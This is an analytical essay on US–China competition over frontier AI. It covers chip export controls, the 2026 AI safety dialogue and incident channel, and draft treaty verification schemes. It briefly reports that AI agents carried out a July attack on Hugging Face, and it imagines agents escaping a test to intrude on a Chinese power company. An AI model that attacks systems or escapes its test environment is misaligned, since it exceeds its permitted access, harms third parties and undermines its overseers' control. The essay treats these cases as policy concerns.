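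California is a partial counterexample. It is home to most of the American labs, so it has the most to lose from regulating them, and it has done so anyway, but it accepted only the less burdensome of two bills. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. He objected that it singled out large models, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

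If the US government is holding back mainly because of what it would lose by acting, more warnings from AI labs will probably have little effect. A serious accident would change the government's calculation by making inaction harmful too, and so would confidence that China would slow down at the same time.

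## The American lead over China, chip controls and the talks of 2026

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 are six months to a year behind the best American ones. The US government tries to preserve this lead by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. It has also agreed to talk with Beijing about the dangers of AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been involved in both policies.

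### How many months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one scale, then measures how long a Chinese model took to match a score an American model had already reached.

Other estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch put the lag at about three months in October 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. These figures are a rough guide to China's lag because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but they exclude closed Chinese models and include open-weight American ones.

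The gap also varies by skill. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest difference in programming and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. That result is now a year old, and the centre works for a government that wants the US to be ahead.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The real lead may be longer, because American labs have models they have not released. Chinese models may also do better on published tests than in ordinary use if their developers trained them with the tests in mind. But the lead could disappear in a day if a spy copied the weights of an unreleased American model.

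The practical value of a lead measured in months depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's models can. If progress slows and doubling takes a year, the same lead means tasks only about 1.5 times as long.

### How DeepSeek changed beliefs

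In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. The following January, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of the underlying model had cost $5.6 million, though this left out research and earlier experiments. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

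Amodei was less impressed. He wrote that month that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect given how quickly training was getting cheaper.

| When | Who | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two to three years |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, on DeepSeek | Seven to ten months |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | Three to six months |
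| January 2026 | Epoch AI | Seven months on average since 2023 |
| 2026 | Amodei | Rarely more than six to twelve months |

Epoch's range of four to fourteen months covers the whole period since 2023, so by its measure the United States never had the lead that Schmidt described. DeepSeek changed beliefs about the gap much more than the gap itself. Sacks later raised his estimate to between six and nine months. President Trump claims a larger lead. "We're leading in AI by a lot," he said in November, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

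### The case for keeping a lead

As in the formal models, a lead can give a lab room to be cautious. An American lab that is seven months ahead could delay a model by three months and still be ahead.

A lead would also protect the United States if the two countries agreed to stop and China secretly carried on. With a seven-month lead, the United States could take two months to discover the cheating and another two to restart its own work without being overtaken. Equal rivals would have to detect cheating almost at once. A leader can therefore accept weaker verification than an equal can, which matters because verification is so difficult for software.

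Defenders need time as well, to fix their software before an open Chinese model has the same abilities. Bessent made a cruder version of this argument on CNBC on 20 November, saying that any AI attack "comes from" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. He is wrong that all attacks come from Chinese models, since OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. His point about defence still has some merit if the labs use their lead to fix software.

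Finally, a country confident of its lead may be more willing to negotiate. Bessent said in Beijing in May that the two countries could discuss AI safety because the United States was ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's belief in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The leading country also has more to offer. In 1972 the American advantage in missile defence helped the United States obtain a freeze on Soviet launchers.

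### Why the lead may not bring safety

These benefits come only if a government is willing to give up some of its lead. When CNBC asked Bessent how America could cooperate with China and still win the race, he answered, "We must stay ahead." A government that refuses to let its lead shrink cannot use that lead to pause. Amodei is more consistent, because he wants to restrict Chinese access to chips and then use the time for safety work, but he does not decide American policy.

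A narrow lead may also encourage the rival to race harder. In several formal models, competitors that are close together face the most pressure to race. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A five-year American lead might discourage China, but no published estimate since DeepSeek's release comes close to that.

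Trump and Xi also both appear to think they can gain by waiting, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). American and Soviet leaders thought much the same in 1946.

Another reply is that the people who describe AI development as a race benefit from doing so. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, treats technology companies as "power brokers" between Washington and Beijing. A lab that presents itself as defending the country against China can ask for lighter regulation and more electricity. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

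Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help America, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both accusations treat safety warnings as attempts to help the rival country, which makes it risky for officials in either country to repeat such warnings.

An interested party can still be right, however. Whether the race is real depends largely on what China is trying to do.

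### What China is trying to do

Published Chinese policy is mostly about using AI. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and devices to be used in 70% of the areas it covers by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well short of superintelligence.

The official texts also discuss more general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI and its risks. Two years later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. China's leaders want to stop depending on the United States, and probably to overtake it eventually, but these statements are not evidence of a crash programme.

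Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that his aim is AGI. These companies' plans are only weak evidence of the Chinese state's aims.

In Washington in September, Xi said the two countries should be in "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side must lose. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They are probably right about the public record, but a programme's absence from official texts is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed.

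Chip orders are harder to fake, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that America now allows them to buy, because they are trying to build their own. If Beijing believed superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything, it would presumably want every good chip it could get. It seems to be preparing for a longer competition, in which independence matters more than speed. This is only an inference, since Chinese companies may have been renting the computing power they needed abroad.

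### How chip controls work

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together for months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, can build. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has persuaded allies to restrict sales of the machines.

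The controls limit how many experiments a Chinese lab can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve, though they do not stop it from having good ideas. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that the ban on advanced chips was its real problem. DeepSeek trained the model beneath R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American rules and that Washington banned in October 2023. The controls take effect slowly because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have and learn to use them more efficiently.

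In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than China could previously buy, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Under licensing rules from January 2026, an outside laboratory must test the chips in the United States, buyers must guard against military use, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

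The administration is divided over these sales. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours them, while Bessent is more cautious. Trump wants to sell only "older chips" and says he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. His point is weakened because Beijing is developing its own chips even if it can buy American ones, and every H200 it buys in the meantime adds to its computing power.

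### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese lab that cannot buy advanced chips could pay a data centre in another country, for example Malaysia, to train its model without importing any hardware. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to prevent this, and filed the text the next day. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of the split inside the government.

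Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The rule covers companies that rent directly and those that rent through an intermediary.

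The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H200s, a figure that also appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

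That is enough to run a model for many customers but not to train a leading one. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H200s would take about 13 months to do 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could apparently rent from several data centres and stay under the limit at each, since the limit applies to a single data centre or a group that shares work. This would help more with serving customers than with training, which needs chips that exchange data constantly.

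The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a foreign data centre will need a licence if it starts using chips it already owns to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

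Courts may have to decide whether BIS can do this. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise companies that the export rules did not cover selling computing power, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

Washington now allows China to buy H200s under licence while making it harder to rent them. If it wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool, renting might be the better thing to allow, because the operator of a data centre in Singapore can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement, while chips already in Shenzhen can't be recovered. Washington could therefore withdraw access to rented chips, whereas the Soviet Union could not have taken back the disclosure of mines it was asked to make in 1946.

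### Beijing's reading of the controls

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has strong options because its mines and refineries supply much of the world's rare earths, gallium and germanium, which American industry needs.

So far Beijing has preferred to stay on good terms with Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Chinese officials know divisions within the administration are behind the latest controls, which gives them a reason to work with the president against his hawks. She advises China, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, to hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the trade truce that runs until 10 January.

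The controls also affect how China interprets American talk about safety. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. The United States openly aims to stay ahead and deny China the means to catch up. To Beijing, a proposal to slow down together could look like a way to make that advantage permanent, which is how Japanese admirals saw the 5:3 naval ratio.

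American officials can answer that China would do the same if it were ahead, and that they have no way to check what a Chinese lab does with a chip. Both answers are reasonable, but they don't make the offer more attractive to China.

### The talks from May to September

In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. Officials discussed the subject again at trade talks the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats usually use such language when the two sides have disagreed politely.

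Xi arrived at the summit during a public argument about the risk of human extinction from AI. He said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump, asked in effect to choose between American AI executives' warnings and the existing policy, wrote that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The summit still produced two results, which each government published in its own words.

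| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

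The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but the text Beijing then published did not use it. The discrepancy could cause trouble later, because Washington might take a future promise about SI to cover all AI, while everyone else takes it to cover only machines smarter than people.

Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what one side would have to tell the other.

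### What an incident channel would need

The channel is meant for cases like the July attack. Suppose American AI agents escaped during a test and got into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from the United States and might assume the US government was behind it. Christopher LaRoche asks in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government could persuade the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

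A phone call between the American and Chinese governments would help only if the caller knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and employ technical staff who could handle the reports. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely trigger.

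Other specialists use different criteria. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and says both leaders should be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

A low threshold for reporting would give more warning, but each report would reveal to the rival something about what a lab's newest models can do and how well the lab controls them. A high threshold would protect secrets, but the channel might then go unused until a crisis had already begun. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Nothing stops a government from describing a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning would be worth most if it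 came before the other side noticed anything.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent set out plans for the dialogue at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him. He also told the audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

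The chip rule came out five days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

According to the Chinese account of the meeting, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, and Xi called for joint work against its safety risks. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Euronews covered both positions in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

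The next day, back in Washington, Trump told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable. He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Even so, this was a change from September, when he had dismissed guardrails. It may not contradict his summit speech, because two governments can agree on rules for themselves while rejecting any that bind the world.

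It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Both governments had promised an exchange, and specialists expected it during or around the Shenzhen summit. The accounts from KJZZ, AsiaOne and Global Times cover the leaders' discussion and mention no session of the dialogue. If Bessent and his Chinese counterparts counted the summit as the exchange, it settled very little in public. Nobody announced a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a date for opening the channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

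### The unwritten promise about military decisions

The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks comes from a single CNBC interview, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

His wording leaves room for disagreement. In the same interview he spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major military actions", which is much narrower. An officer who approves a computer's list of fifty targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision but has hardly made it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice.

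The American military has similar ambitions. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones. In February the administration had punished Anthropic partly for refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The promise that Bessent described would allow this much automation, so long as a person orders each major operation.

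In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity but is less firmly backed. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, because the difference between a weapon that needs human permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a line of software. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests was also informal, but seismometers and air samples would reveal a large explosion.

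The promise could still be useful, because each side has its own reasons to keep it. No general wants a faulty program to start a war. In a trust game, a public statement can help because each side learns what the other expects. The two militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That group could turn the leaders' conversation into written definitions, if the leaders wanted it to.

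### Whether rivals this close can agree on more

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The events of November mostly support both views. In Shenzhen, neither government gave up any chips, models or research, and Washington tightened its controls on the day of the meeting.

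But a close race does not by itself prevent rivals from agreeing to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in 1972, when they froze their missile launchers and limited their defences. They could do so because each could count the other's silos by satellite and expected to gain from stopping one of the other's programmes. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent way to check compliance with limits on AI, and each still hopes to come out ahead. If either of those conditions changed, two close rivals might accept a limit more easily than a leader and a distant follower would, since neither would be asking the other to stay behind.

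Rivals' agreements to warn each other have sometimes come shortly before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents, eight months before the SALT agreements. The earlier agreements did not cause the later ones, because in both cases negotiators had already been working on limits for years. There are no such negotiations on AI, so the incident channel could be a first step or the only agreement the United States and China reach.

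Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the two countries begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Acting at home may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. No federal law requires American labs to report accidents to the government, and the White House Accord relies on the companies to police themselves. The United States could therefore currently promise China prompt warning only of accidents that American companies chose to disclose.

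## Proposals for binding limits on frontier AI and how they would be checked

A channel for reporting accidents doesn't restrict what either country can build. A binding limit would, so each government would want proof that the other was complying. Researchers have worked out detailed terms that such a limit might include, such as the number of chips a company could keep without declaring them. Proving compliance is harder, partly because one country's efforts to check can themselves threaten the other.

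### When inspectors see too much

Two rival states could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less on their armed forces, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle is the trade-off between transparency and security that also troubled the negotiators of 1946. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

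In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. For a deal to work, the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the other state has no incentive to cheat. But the monitoring state must not learn anything so useful that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, so no deal is possible.

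How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how quickly cheating could succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful secret build-up is worth 20 to the cheater, each attempt costs 0.5, and the other side can offer a reward of at most 5 for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers an attempt. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, Coe and Vaynman's formula (ignoring the small discount for delay) requires a 22% chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 63%. A lab that already has its chips could train a new model within months, so an AI agreement would probably need close monitoring.

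Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example of the trade-off at its worst. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Because of the obstruction, the inspections never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

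Better equipment can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 relied on narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. An equivalent for AI would be a device that reports only whether a data centre is training a forbidden model.

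Coe and Vaynman also say that a neutral inspectorate can help by keeping what it learns to itself, though only if both sides trust it, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq to spy. Openness helps too, they say, because open societies are easier to watch without inspectors. By that reasoning, Washington would need inspectors in China more than Beijing would need them in the United States, even though Chinese companies publish many of their models. Vaynman has since argued that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

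### Weapons that look like ordinary business

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. Battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, so the naval powers of 1922 could do without inspectors. A uranium enrichment plant can make either fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments can tolerate that because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

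Arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian use and is also spread throughout the army and the economy. Satellites had become such a technology by the late 1970s, when the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle listed as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. American officials thought that only inspections could settle such questions, but they would not let Soviet inspectors near their spacecraft, and the talks failed.

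Like satellites, and unlike battleships, AI is hard to sort into military and civilian kinds. The same model can answer customers' questions and plan a cyberattack, and inspecting the data centre that runs it could expose trade secrets and the model's weights. A treaty limiting only military AI would therefore be close to impossible to check. A limit on all large training runs is more promising because inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for, though it would also stop peaceful work. The Acheson-Lilienthal report took the same approach to uranium mines in 1946.

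Governments could instead agree to limit how they use AI, for example by promising not to attack hospitals with it. They could detect a violation without inspecting data centres, but only after the attack, which is too late if the danger is an AI system that nobody can stop.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for a limit on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Their treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

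The treaty relies on a count of the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
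| Above 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1's base model, three times what the treaty would allow, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the treaty's limit. People could keep using the models they already have. The treaty limits further training separately because between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training by the middle of 2025, and anyone can download many of them and try to improve them.

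Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and some useful technology, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They say the political will for it does not exist. They therefore outline smaller first steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to attack power grids or hospitals with AI, and a hotline between the two governments. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles that hotline, but it does not commit either side to the rest of the plan.

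### Sixteen chips

The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared group of this size could therefore run small experiments but would take a very long time to exceed the main limit.

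Owners would keep their chips, but governments would send a coordinating body a register of every cluster's location and contents, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the buildings. They could require slower cables between chips, because training a model involves far more data passing between chips than running one does. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

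New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips and could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think a cluster of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

A register of chip clusters could also be used to choose targets in a war. Soviet leaders had reason to fear the survey of their resources that Baruch wanted in 1946, and a government that thinks a war over Taiwan is possible could fear a register of its clusters. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could disable its chips more easily.

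### Limits on research

A ceiling on computing power alone would not hold back AI for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, each year, better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third of what it was. A single invention can reduce it by more, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold.

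The treaty would therefore forbid research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also forbid work on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small sites that inspectors might miss. Researchers could continue to work on AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

Monitoring researchers would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite the common belief that only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track their jobs and place auditors in some of the organisations that employ them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some relevant training. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could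 work on a new approach to AI without any intelligence agency noticing.

American nuclear law offers a partial precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946 it has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though the courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this. Secrecy would be hard to impose on AI because companies and universities in many countries already know how to train large models. The line between permitted and forbidden work would also be hard to draw, because a scientist who discovers why a model behaves badly may also discover how to make it more capable.

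### A veto over inspections but not over attacks

An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A country that suspected a secret project in another could request a challenge inspection, and the other country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because approval requires consensus, the treaty as drafted would let either council member block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

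The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. The superpowers argued over similar numbers of inspections for nuclear tests, but they could count the suspicious earthquakes, whereas nobody knows how many suspicious data centres there would be.

Violations would lead first to sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden development could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. The acting party would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

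A government could therefore veto an inspection of its data centre but not an attack on it, which gives it a strong reason to let the inspectors in. However, one country could also go to war based on its own intelligence, as the United States did over Iraq. Copying the chemical weapons rule on inspections would reduce that danger without weakening the rest of the treaty.

Countries that refused to join could buy AI chips from members only in rare cases and would face the same threat of attack. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign if the United States and China do. They are probably right about countries that depend on imported chips, as nearly all do.

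### When the limits would end

An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a party withdraws. Finke surveyed major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defines when its purpose has been achieved. This matters little for a ban on germ weapons, because nobody will want it lifted. But a limit on AI also holds back medicines and economic growth, so governments will want to know what would lift it.

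The simplest condition for ending a limit is a date. Everyone can agree on whether it has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show that AI has become safe. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to race and lobbying against renewal. A finding by scientists that the danger has passed would fit the limit's purpose better, and Scher and colleagues want something like it. But a government that worried mostly about unemployment might not accept the finding of a panel that had studied extinction. Finke also considers a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will obey its safety rules. The parties would then have to agree in advance on which problems matter most, which would be difficult because they may have signed for different reasons.

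Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, at the start of which the parties set up a new organisation. When the period ends, the organisation specifies the conditions under which development can safely continue. Postponing the hardest decision may be the only way to get the parties to sign. But they could still be arguing about the conditions when the limits expire, so the treaty would need to specify what happens until the conditions are agreed.

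The two proposals differ most on early withdrawal. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or destroy its declared clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked after leaving if it worked toward superintelligence.

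No great power has accepted exit terms like that. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it had to wait only six months. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling its data centres first. But under Finke's terms it could leave with its chips intact and start training the day its notice ran out. Scher and colleagues suggest the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut the clusters down permanently. Finke assumes no such switches exist, which is realistic for now. Any army that came to depend on AI would also be reluctant to let its main rival control those switches.

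### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts to work out how governments could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing what their owners claimed and that there were no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, any of which could in theory do both if fully developed. The last column of the table gives an obvious way around each layer.

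| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and older chips may need replacing | Put a hidden flaw in the chip when making it |
| Network taps | A device copies data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs design and testing | Disguise forbidden work as permitted traffic, or tamper with the device |
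| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters show how hard chips are working, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared job | Needs research and secure computers | Submit code that passes the partial repeat, or understate the chips' efficiency |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations and receive protection | Could start now | Use a small, loyal team and threaten anyone who talks |
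| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now | Rehearse the answers |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages | In use already | Hide the work, or dismiss the accuser's evidence as invented |

A company could hide a secret project from the power meters by understating how efficiently it uses its chips. Suppose it says a job ran at 30% of the chips' peak speed, but the job really ran at 45%. The job took only two thirds of the time the company claimed, which left the other third for the secret project. The meters would show the chips busy throughout. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the company's best engineers could have run the job.

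Several imperfect layers of checks can work well together. If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it would have only a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. But the layers are not fully independent, because a government that can frighten its scientists into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ weapons programme for 16 years.

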